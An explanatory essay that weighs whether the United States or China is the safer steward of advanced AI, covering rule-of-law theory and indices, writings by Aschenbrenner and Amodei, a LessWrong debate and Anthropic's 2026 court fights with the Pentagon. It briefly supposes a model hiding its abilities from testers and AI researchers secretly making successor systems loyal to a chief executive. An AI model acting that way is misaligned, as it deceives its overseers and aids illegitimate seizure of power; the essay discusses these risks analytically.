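# Rule of law, political institutions and whether the United States or China is the safer steward of advanced AI

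## The question and the argument behind it

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general AI systems. Many Americans who work on AI, including some who run AI companies, think the United States should stay ahead. Besides commercial and military reasons, they often give a political one. American courts can overrule the government, voters can remove it, and newspapers can print what it would rather keep quiet. China has a single ruling party that no court, election or newspaper can remove from power. On this view, the United States is the safer steward of advanced AI. A steward is the country whose government and developers decide how to build, release and use the technology. Advanced AI means today's most capable general systems and the stronger ones that developers are trying to build.

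### Who builds advanced AI, and who can give them orders

The American developers are private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their managers decide what to train and when to release it, unless a law or a lawful order stops them. Several bodies share the power to make such laws and orders. Congress passes federal statutes and controls spending. The president directs the federal agencies and commands the armed forces. The fifty states pass their own laws. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) recounts how Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium. If a court finds an action by any of these bodies unlawful, it can annul it.

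The president's share of this power has proved large. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by naming the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic said no American company had received that label before, according to Quartz's *Can the U.S. win an AI arms race against China*. Fortune reported that in June 2026 the White House shut down Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's models were back online by 1 July, after what Fortune called a two-week standoff.

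The leading Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are also companies that have customers and investors and compete with one another. But they work under a party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the government, the courts and the army, and Xi Jinping heads the Party, the state and the armed forces. The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises the assessments that chatbots need for a licence, and the law requires companies to register their algorithms. Werbach, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, judged in late 2025 that China had been more aggressive than the United States in adopting laws on AI.

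The extent of the Party's control over a developer's daily work is harder to establish. In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic asserted that the Party would have had first access to a model like Mythos if a Chinese developer had built it first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, granted in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) that this claim has some merit, since Chinese rules might require a developer to tell the government about software vulnerabilities its model finds. He also cited research showing that the rules do not make clear who must report or which flaws are serious enough to report, and that the responsible ministry may be unable to handle the volume of reports.

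In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Anthropic gave a similar estimate in May, putting the American lead at several months or more, though it called such estimates uncertain. The gap in computing power is much wider. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing performance as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic is an interested party, because it competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter limits on chip sales to them.

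In this debate, a lead is the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of the other's, not how widely those systems are used. Ding emphasizes this difference because he found that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and he expects AI to spread slowly too. If he is right, a lead of a few months matters less than either side supposes, though it could matter a great deal if AI soon speeds up its own development.

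### Safer against what?

People who ask which country would be the better steward are often asking about several things at once, such as freedom, competence or a fair division of the wealth AI may bring. Safety is narrower but still includes three dangers.

One danger is accidents and loss of control. An AI system may act against its developers' intentions in a way that nobody can readily stop, and the people responsible may miss the warning signs or continue anyway. A second is abuse by those in command. A president, party leader or chief executive might use an AI system that obeys them to spy on and repress a population, or to carry out a power grab, which means taking or keeping power outside the rules. A third is war between states, either because one side feels strong enough to attack or because the other fears what will happen if it waits.

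A country's institutions may reduce one of these risks but leave another unchanged or make it worse. A government with close control over its developers might catch a dangerous system early, then use a well-behaved one against its own citizens. A government that treats its citizens scrupulously might still frighten its rivals into war. The answer also depends on whose safety is meant. An American, a Chinese citizen and a Nigerian could weigh the same facts and reach different answers, since only the American can vote in American elections.

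### Where the argument comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, to bring a decisive military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares this advantage with the one the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's technology was twenty or thirty years more advanced. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi deaths. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

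Aschenbrenner then argues that dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might disobey, desert or mount a coup, and that no dictatorship has yet lasted for ever. A robotic army and police force, programmed for perfect obedience, would remove that weakness, and whoever commanded it could keep power indefinitely. He writes that he does not know what the right values are, and he puts his faith in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption" rather than in the superiority of American values. These mechanisms let a free society discover its mistakes and change course, which a permanent dictatorship cannot do.

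He also argues that American developers with a lead of only two months would rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of China. A two-year lead would let them spend six months making their systems trustworthy and still be ahead. He considers an arms-control treaty fanciful, because each side would have too much to gain by breaking out of it.

In *The Project*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner argues that company bosses should not control such a technology in the United States. He predicts a government-led programme by 2027 or 2028 and thinks the country will need it whoever is president. He writes that courts, the constitution, and norms such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have kept the American government in check for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He calls this a Burkean argument, after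 Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of long-established institutions. But he notes in a footnote that neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He would rather not repeat that, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees no strong reason to think that AI will inherently favour democracy, and some reason to think the opposite, since it improves propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, develops AI quickly and keeps chips from its adversaries. The coalition then uses the resulting military superiority as a threat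 and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued in reply that the strategy would damage American security.

In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, of January 2026, Amodei is more worried about how democracies might misuse AI. He ranks those who might use it to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines strong AI with autocracy and a working surveillance state. Democracies with leading AI come second, ahead of other undemocratic states with large datacentres and of AI companies. Amodei writes that democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but that many of these work because repression takes a lot of people, some of whom will refuse. With AI, he argues, it would take very few. He adds that some of these safeguards are already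 eroding in some democracies.

Amodei says the US government could probably record every conversation held in a public place without breaching the constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would like new civil-liberties laws, perhaps a constitutional amendment, and proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He still wants the United States to lead, but concedes that its present laws will not be enough.

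### A question from outside

In April 2025, Tomás B. (2025) posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long history of debate about the risks of AI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG is the United States government. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, and asked why a foreigner should then prefer the American one. People such as Aschenbrenner and Amodei seemed to treat the answer as an axiom.

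The highest-voted reply, by Erich Grunewald, focused on institutions rather than national values. He wrote that censorship and state control of the media make it less likely that the world would hear of a warning sign or a reckless decision in China, and cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID as a precedent. The United States also has more checks: voters, a free press, the judiciary and a large number of nonprofit organisations. These might improve regulation, push a government project towards responsible choices, or stop someone who tried to concentrate power with an early system. Grunewald added that hardly anyone ever chooses between advanced AI in America and advanced AI in China. He thought the realistic choice was closer to one between China developing it six to twelve months after the United States and China developing it three to six months after.

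Jackson Wagner thought people should ask whether a country's developers are likely to produce an obedient superintelligence before asking what its leaders would do with one. He saw far less thinking about the first question in China. Mitchell Porter pointed him to a 2024 report in which Concordia AI counted nearly fifteen Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI systems.

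Other commenters doubted that the American advantage extended to the country's leaders. One, Afterimage, complained that defenders of the United States kept comparing the American people with the Chinese leadership. Afterimage wrote that the gap shrinks when leaders are compared with leaders, especially for someone who lives in neither country. Afterimage thought both governments would probably take control of the technology as it became powerful, as any government would if a private firm were about to build the first nuclear bomb. Afterimage still slightly favored the United States, and thought the best argument for it was that the president would be gone in under four years.

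A user called sanyer raised the most far-reaching objection, arguing that whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, and that the checks and balances that define a democracy would give way. Porter made a similar point, that neither the *Communist Manifesto* nor the *Federalist Papers* was written with agents of godlike power in mind. A user called mako yass answered that a takeover would need a whole group of researchers willing to commit an obvious crime, trust one another completely and keep it secret. In reply, sanyer said that the researchers might themselves be AI systems with orders to make their successors secretly loyal to the chief executive.

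### Five premises

People in this debate talk past one another partly because the argument has several steps and each person attacks or defends a different one. The steps are as follows.

1. The United States has more rule of law and accountability than China.
2. These institutions bind the people who build and command advanced AI.
3. Binding them in this way makes disaster less likely.
4. The institutions would still hold once AI is very powerful.
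5. A lead for the better-governed country makes the whole world safer.

Rule of law means that public, general rules bind rulers too and that independent courts can enforce them. Accountability is the duty of those in power to explain their acts to someone who can punish or remove them. A country can have much of both and still fail to apply them to AI, so the second premise needs its own support. Judges may protect contracts and newspapers very well without knowing about a secret weapons programme. The United States had elections and an independent judiciary when it ran the Manhattan Project in secret.

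Even if the law does bind developers and officials, the argument still has to explain why that makes AI safer. The usual explanation is that people take more care when they expect to answer for what they do, and that outsiders can catch and correct the mistakes they still make. Aschenbrenner's remarks on error correction and Grunewald's on openness are part of this explanation. But rules do not always improve safety, because they can also slow a necessary decision or protect a company that a sensible government would want to stop.

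Constitutional limits work largely because rulers need officials to carry out orders, soldiers to enforce them and workers to pay taxes. Very powerful AI could reduce that need. Aschenbrenner appeals to the long record of these limits, but Amodei and sanyer point out that the record comes entirely from a world in which rulers did need other people.

The first four premises, if true, show at most that the United States would run its own AI more safely than China would run its own. The last premise is needed to show that foreigners gain from an American lead and that a longer lead is better than a shorter one. Ding, for instance, is not convinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes. Given Grunewald's correction, the premise is about the value of a few extra months.

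The conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all five hold at about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). The argument would then give less support to the United States than any one of its premises seems to, though this would not make China the safer steward. The premises can also hold for one danger and fail for another. Elections and courts, for example, may protect well against a power grab but have little effect on a technical accident.

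### The rival argument

The best case for China's system relies on the Communist Party's interest in staying in power and doesn't require the Party to be benevolent. In the LessWrong debate, the user MattJ argued that autocrats usually fear any opposition, and that a superintelligence could be a powerful adversary, either by itself or in the hands of the ruler's competitors. Autocratic states might therefore handle it more cautiously and restrict it more. If a developer lost control of a system in the United States, the company would risk its business and the president would risk the next election. A ruling party would risk losing power altogether, which gives it a strong reason to look for the problem early.

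The Party also has the means to act on that fear. It can issue an order without winning a legislative vote or defending the order before an independent judge. It can also restrain all its developers at once, so that none of them gains by holding out while the others comply. China's licensing assessments and algorithm registry already give officials a view of what companies are releasing. An American government that wanted to halt a training run might first have to find a statute that allowed it, and then face a lawsuit from the company.

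Speed matters most in a crisis, and defenders of China's system can use Aschenbrenner's work to support their case. In *The Project* he imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and officials must make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. He thinks ordinary regulation could not keep up, and compares the task to fighting a war. He concludes that Washington should take charge, but a reader could accept the same description and prefer a state that already works by command. Rafael Harth argued roughly this in the LessWrong debate, saying that preventing terrible outcomes will probably take drastic action and that he had, if anything, less faith in the American government to take it.

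Someone who argues this way can accept that the United States has more rule of law than China, and that its laws bind its developers, but still dispute that this makes disaster less likely. Judges can block a president's prudent actions as well as reckless ones.

The rival argument is strongest on accidents and loss of control. It is weaker on abuse, though Porter maintained that China has its own checks and balances, and that the masses would force the Party back on track if a leader became an unpopular dictator. On war, its defenders can argue that American idealism is itself a danger. One commenter under *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* preferred American values but noted that Americans consider them true for everyone, including the Taliban. The commenter thought a Chinese system might regard Confucian thought as good for China and leave foreigners to philosophies it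 considered inferior, and feared that the American attitude made the worst outcome, a single power ruling the world, more likely.

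## What the rule of law is, and how the two countries compare

The case for American stewardship starts from the claim that the United States has more rule of law than China. Few people in the debate dispute this. But people define the rule of law in different ways, and some definitions decide the comparison without any evidence about either country.

### Thin and thick accounts

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to give his country new laws and fails in eight ways. Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures.

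1. There must be general rules, so that officials do not decide every case afresh.
2. The government must publish the rules.
3. The rules must apply to future conduct, not to what people have already done.
4. People must be able to understand them.
5. They must not contradict one another.
6. People must be able to obey them.
7. They must not change so often that nobody can plan.
8. Officials must act on the rules as published.

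Fuller thought a government that failed completely on any one of these would have no legal system. The eighth is the hardest for an autocracy, because a ruler can publish clear and stable rules for everyone else and still ignore them when they are inconvenient.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law at Oxford, kept much of this list in his essay *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977) and added the institutions needed to enforce it. He wanted independent judges, fair hearings, courts that ordinary people can reach, and judicial review, a court's power to annul unlawful acts of government. Philosophers call his account thin because it leaves open what the laws require. Raz compared the rule of law to a knife's sharpness, which helps the owner cut whatever they mean to cut. He accepted that a country that denied human rights and persecuted religious minorities could, in principle, meet his standard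 better than the Western democracies do.

Thicker accounts of the rule of law include rights. Tom Bingham, a senior British judge, answered Raz in *The Rule of Law* (2010) that a state which savagely represses part of its people does not observe the rule of law, however carefully it drafts the statutes that authorise the repression. The *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025), a yearly comparison by the World Justice Project, an American non-profit, also uses a thick definition, which includes human rights and open government alongside impartial courts. Some writers go further and include democracy.

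A very thick definition makes the first premise true almost by stipulation, since a one-party state that censors its press fails before anyone examines its courts. The thin definition is a fair test for China. China publishes its laws, and most are clear enough to follow. But it falls short on Fuller's eighth requirement and on Raz's requirement of independent judges, because no court can hold the Communist Party to the rules when its leaders want to depart from them.

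### What the rule of law is not

Under rule by law, rulers use law to govern others but are not bound by it themselves. Such a government can do well on the first seven of Fuller's requirements. Since 1999 China's constitution has contained the phrase *yifa zhiguo*, "governing the country according to law", which fits rule by law and rule of law equally well.

Democracy is also separate from the rule of law. Under British rule, Hong Kong had independent courts, but London appointed its governor. In El Salvador, voters re-elected President Nayib Bukele by a landslide in 2024 while the police held tens of thousands of people under emergency powers. The World Justice Project ranked the country 114th of 143 for the rule of law in 2025.

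State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, whether or not they are lawful. China has a great deal of it. *Shooting the Suns*, an Ideas Letter essay on China and AI, gives the example of 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway built in under sixteen years. The essay uses a test from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think countries prosper when a strong state faces a society strong enough to push back. According to the essay, China has a strong state, but its society has very little power to push back, because the authorities have consistently suppressed independent organising and the constitution rules out any challenge to the Party's leadership.

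These distinctions matter for AI because a serious breach of the rule of law could save a great many lives. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a half-trained model has begun to hide its abilities from the engineers testing it, and a minister orders the developer to stop the training run that night. The order rests on no published rule, applies to only one company, forbids staff to mention it, and cannot be challenged in court. It breaks Fuller's requirements of generality and publication and Raz's requirement of review. But it also prevents a disaster that would have killed many people if training had continued for another week.

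A defender of the rule of law can grant all this and still object to the minister's power. Next month the same minister might sign an identical order to ruin a company whose owner supports the opposition, and nobody outside could tell the two orders apart. The minister might also be honestly mistaken. Since the staff are not allowed to talk, nobody would find out, and the next minister would make the same mistake.

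Legislators could get most of the benefit lawfully. A published statute could allow emergency shutdowns on stated grounds, keep each order sealed, and require a judge with security clearance to review it within three days. The United States has had a secret surveillance court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, since 1978, although critics complain that it usually hears only the government's side and seldom refuses its requests. Under such a statute, the training run would stop just as fast. Lawfulness and safety would still conflict if the statute's drafters did not foresee the danger, or if the judge wrongly let the run restart. Both are plausible with a technology this new, so a country could be more lawful than its rival and still be less safe in a particular emergency.

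### The dual state

Ernst Fraenkel practised labour law in Berlin until he fled the Nazis in 1938, and he published *The Dual State* in America in 1941. He had noticed that German courts kept enforcing contracts, leases and company law while the secret police acted without legal restraint. He called the lawful half the normative state and the lawless half the prerogative state. Political officials decided, case by case, which half a matter belonged to, so the ordinary law protected people only as long as those officials allowed it. Fraenkel thought the normative state survived because private business needed predictable rules.

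Several scholars think this describes China well. Fu Hualing, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, used it in *Duality and China's Struggle for Legal Autonomy* (2019), and Eva Pils has argued that the prerogative side has grown again under Xi Jinping. The harshest example is Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other minorities since 2016. By some estimates in The Ideas Letter, officials have held up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han people in camps. They grade detainees for ideological "dangerousness" and assign them to further detention, the formal courts or surveillance. Officials therefore decide who gets a trial, which is the power Fraenkel put at the centre of his account.

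The Party leads the ordinary courts too. At each level of government, a Party political-legal committee oversees the police, prosecutors and judges, and the Party chooses senior judges before the local legislature votes on them. The constitution protects courts from interference by administrative bodies, public organisations and individuals, but does not list the Party. Citizens can sue government agencies, and sometimes win, but no court can annul a national statute. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then the country's chief justice, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence.

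Most cases in China interest no senior official, and judges seem to decide many of them on the law. Renjun Bian studied 1,663 Chinese patent judgments from 2014 and found that patent holders won about 80% of them, and that foreign owners did at least as well as Chinese ones. The sample covers only judgments that the courts chose to publish, so it may make them look fairer than they are. But Yuen Yuen Ang and Nan Jia found in *Perverse Complementarity* (2014) that private firms with political connections were more willing than others to take disputes to court. One explanation is that these firms expected their connections to help them there.

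Taisu Zhang and Tom Ginsburg disagree with part of the dual-state reading. In *China's Turn Toward Law* (2019), they argued that Xi had strengthened legal institutions, made courts more professional and reduced local officials' control over them, because uniform rules help the central leadership secure obedience from distant provinces. If they are right, Chinese law binds many officials, but it does so on behalf of the top leaders, who would command advanced AI.

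Since 2025 Americans have applied Fraenkel's theory to their own country. In *America Is Watching the Rise of a Dual State* (2025), an essay in *The Atlantic*, University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq argued that the Trump administration was building a zone where the law does not apply, while courts continued to work normally for most people. His evidence included the pardons for those who attacked the Capitol in January 2021, the removal of career prosecutors and inspectors general, and the president's claim that he and the attorney general alone interpret the law for the executive branch.

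A US court can rule that a president broke the law without reversing what he did. This happened with the inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within. President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice that a statute requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued.

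By contrast, in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers statute did not authorise the president's sweeping tariffs, which were the centre of his economic policy. The administration gave those tariffs up and announced a new one under a different statute the same day. The ruling still placed some constraint on the president, because he had to find another statute, and no Chinese court has the power to constrain Xi in this way.

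Huq's comparison is best read as a claim about direction. The United States has had lawless zones before, such as the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and the early years of the Guantánamo prison camp. In China the Party draws the line between the two halves, and nobody outside the Party can contest it. In the United States, judges, states, journalists and private litigants still contest where the line falls every week, and they sometimes win.

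### What the indices measure

The World Justice Project tries to measure all this on a scale from 0 to 1. For its 2025 edition it surveyed over 215,000 members of the public in 143 countries and jurisdictions, and lawyers and scholars there completed more than 4,100 questionnaires. It sorts the results into eight factors. Four cover how far others can limit the government's powers, how corrupt the government is, how open it is and how well it enforces regulations. The other four cover basic rights, safety from crime and violence, the civil courts and the criminal courts. The overall score is the average of all eight.

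In that edition, the second most recent, the United States scored 0.68 and ranked 27th, while China scored 0.48 and ranked 92nd. The gap of 0.20 is about the same as that between the United States and Denmark, which ranked first with 0.90. China's score had risen by 0.8% in a year, while the American score had fallen by 2.8%. Only Russia, Sudan, Mozambique and Togo had larger declines.

The Constraints on Government Powers factor bears most directly on who controls advanced AI. It covers whether the legislature, courts and independent auditors can check the government in practice, whether officials are punished for misconduct, whether the press and civil society can criticise without fear, and whether power changes hands lawfully. The World Justice Project ranked the United States 36th on this factor, well below its 20th place for open government. Van der Klok reports in *Rule of Law Recession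 Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds* that the American score on this factor fell from 0.81 in 2016 to 0.63 in 2025. The component for punishing official misconduct fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Since each factor is an eighth of the total, the decline in this one accounts for over a third of the fall in the overall American score since 2016. In past editions, China has ranked near the bottom on this factor, far below its overall place.

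V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, relies on country experts, typically five or more for each indicator. Its Liberal Democracy Index combines the quality of elections with a liberal component covering civil liberties, the rule of law, and checks on the executive by courts and the legislature. Half the weight goes to the product of the two parts, so when both decline, a country's score falls faster than a simple average would.

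The American score on this index fell from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 for 2025, which put the country 51st of 179. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores in the dataset, which goes back to 1789, followed a larger one-year drop. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the American decline chiefly to Congress. Its measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a hundred years, while the electoral measures stayed stable. The report places China in the lowest group in the world, alongside North Korea and Myanmar. China's score in earlier editions was about 0.04.

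Other ratings of the United States have also fallen, but by much less. Pew Research Center presented V-Dem's figures alongside the Freedom in the World score, which is out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which is out of 10. A fourth series combines the overall scores for 2015 to 2024 on the World Justice Project's *United States* page with the score from the 2025 edition.

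| Rating of the United States | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Justice Project, overall | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | −2.8% |
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | −24% |
| Freedom in the World | 90 | 84 | 81 | −3.6% |
| EIU Democracy Index | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 | −2.5% |

The scales differ, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but V-Dem's figure is far from the others. This is partly because V-Dem gives heavy weight to the checks on the president that changed most in 2025, while the others spread their weight across matters such as corruption and crime, which hardly changed.

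More recent evidence points the same way. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) covers July to October 2026 and rates one area of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as of serious concern. Talev's *Poll* (2026), written for Axios, reports a survey of 23,683 American adults in which 56% said the rule of law was weaker than a decade earlier and 14% said it was stronger. Only 28% believed that political leaders who ignored it would be held to account.

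### How far to trust the scores

Readers may suspect that the experts behind these ratings share a political outlook. Most are academics, and in 2025 the Trump administration was in open conflict with American universities. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) describes the art for V-Dem's latest report as a tattered American flag with "S.O.S." sprayed across it, which could add to that suspicion. Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned expert ratings more generally in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of the worldwide decline that expert ratings showed. They suggested that gloomy news coverage might have led experts to rate countries more harshly.

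V-Dem's researchers replied that they found no such drift in their experts' standards, and that modern leaders weaken democracy in ways that simple counts miss. For example, a president who ignores Congress for a year does not change the number of elections lost. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the American score in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so even the top is far below the previous year's 0.75. This range accounts for random disagreement among experts but would not reveal a bias they all share. The public surveys behind the World Justice Project's index are a partial check on such a bias, and they support a decline, though a gentler one.

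Public surveys have weaknesses too. People judge their government against what they expect of it, so someone who has never seen a court rule against a national leader may not think to rate the courts lower for that. A Chinese respondent may also think it unwise to be frank with a stranger.

Averaging the factors causes more trouble for the AI question than either of these. Hong Kong scored 0.72 in 2025, above the United States, five years after Beijing imposed a national security law under which the authorities have jailed most of the leading opposition politicians. It ranked 24th again in the 2026 edition. *法治指數香港排名前列* (2026), from the Hong Kong government's Information Services Department, noted that the territory still ranked ahead of some Western countries that criticise its record, and credited the security laws for its rise to seventh in the world on order and security. The United Arab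 Emirates and Rwanda, neither of which is a democracy, also made the top forty in 2025. An opinion article in China Daily (2025) used the index to defend China, focusing on law and order and on regulatory enforcement, where it said the country ranks well above the world average.

Safe streets and honest inspectors are real goods, and Raz would have expected some autocracies to provide them. But an average lets a country offset weak limits on its rulers with low crime, and low crime is no protection against a leader with an obedient AI system. The factor on government powers is therefore a better guide than the overall rank to the danger that leaders will abuse AI. For accidents, regulatory enforcement may matter as much as limits on government, and China's defenders have a reasonable case there.

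The United States is one of many countries where the rule of law is weakening. The World Justice Project found that 68% of countries declined in 2025, and LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026) reports that the score for checks on government power fell even in New Zealand, which ranks seventh in the world. But the American decline is steeper than most, and it has been concentrated in the checks that the case for American stewardship relies on.

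The first premise is still true. The gap between the two countries is about a fifth of the scale on the World Justice Project's overall measure and about half of it on V-Dem's. It is widest on the power of courts, legislators and critics to stop the country's leaders, and much narrower in ordinary commercial justice and routine enforcement. The American score for limits on government power has dropped by 0.18 in nine years. Another nine years at that rate would bring it to 0.45, lower than China's current overall score.

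## Whether an AI company can refuse or contest its government's orders

The second premise is that courts and laws bind the people who build and command advanced AI. The hardest person to bind is a head of government who commands an army, because judges who rule firmly on patents and leases often defer to claims of national security. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested this premise in two federal courts in 2026.

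### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers, such as permission to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California recounted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits did not trouble the Pentagon at first. Officials gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

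That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic lifted most of them but kept these two. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet fight reliably on its own. Anthropic also argued that legislators had written surveillance law without foreseeing what AI could do with information about Americans. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put an any-lawful-use clause into every AI contract.

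On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president compel companies to supply the armed forces. The two threats implied both that Claude endangered the military and that the military could not do without it.

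Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had stopped using Claude.

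### Two statutes, two courts

In American procurement law, a supply-chain risk is roughly the danger that someone will tamper with equipment the government buys. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes that define this danger differently. Congress wrote one, section 3252 of the military code, after becoming concerned in 2010 about attacks on defence systems through foreign suppliers. It passed the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to designations under the 2018 act, so Anthropic had to sue in two places, which it did on 9 March.

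| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Whose tampering counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Emergency relief | Granted, 26 March | Refused, 8 April |
| Ruling on the merits | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September (2–1) |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commerce and the designation under section 3252. It did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

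The D.C. Circuit reached a different outcome in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the other designation, leaving legal questions they called "novel and difficult" for later. They thought a suspension would do more harm than the designation, because it would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI in the middle of a war. The designation, they wrote, carried "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the combined effect was that Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could serve other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

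Lin decided the rest of her case on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it none of the notice that the Fifth Amendment requires. Much of her evidence on motive came from officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level was rising. Two days after the date on that memo, he emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

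Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, because an adversary who sabotages a system works covertly and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never told Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he took the risk assessment from Michael, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin rejected Anthropic's broader claim that the president had exceeded his powers, because the company had not shown clearly enough which limit he had crossed.

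A month later, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation in the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the judges used dictionaries to interpret the 2018 act, taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk because of what it did, whatever its reasons. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, thinks this turns a protection against foreign spies into a way of coercing suppliers.

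The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It held that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not from its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority but also considered the act's history. She concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a certain threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argued that the dangers Congress had in mind were different from those the dictionary suggests.

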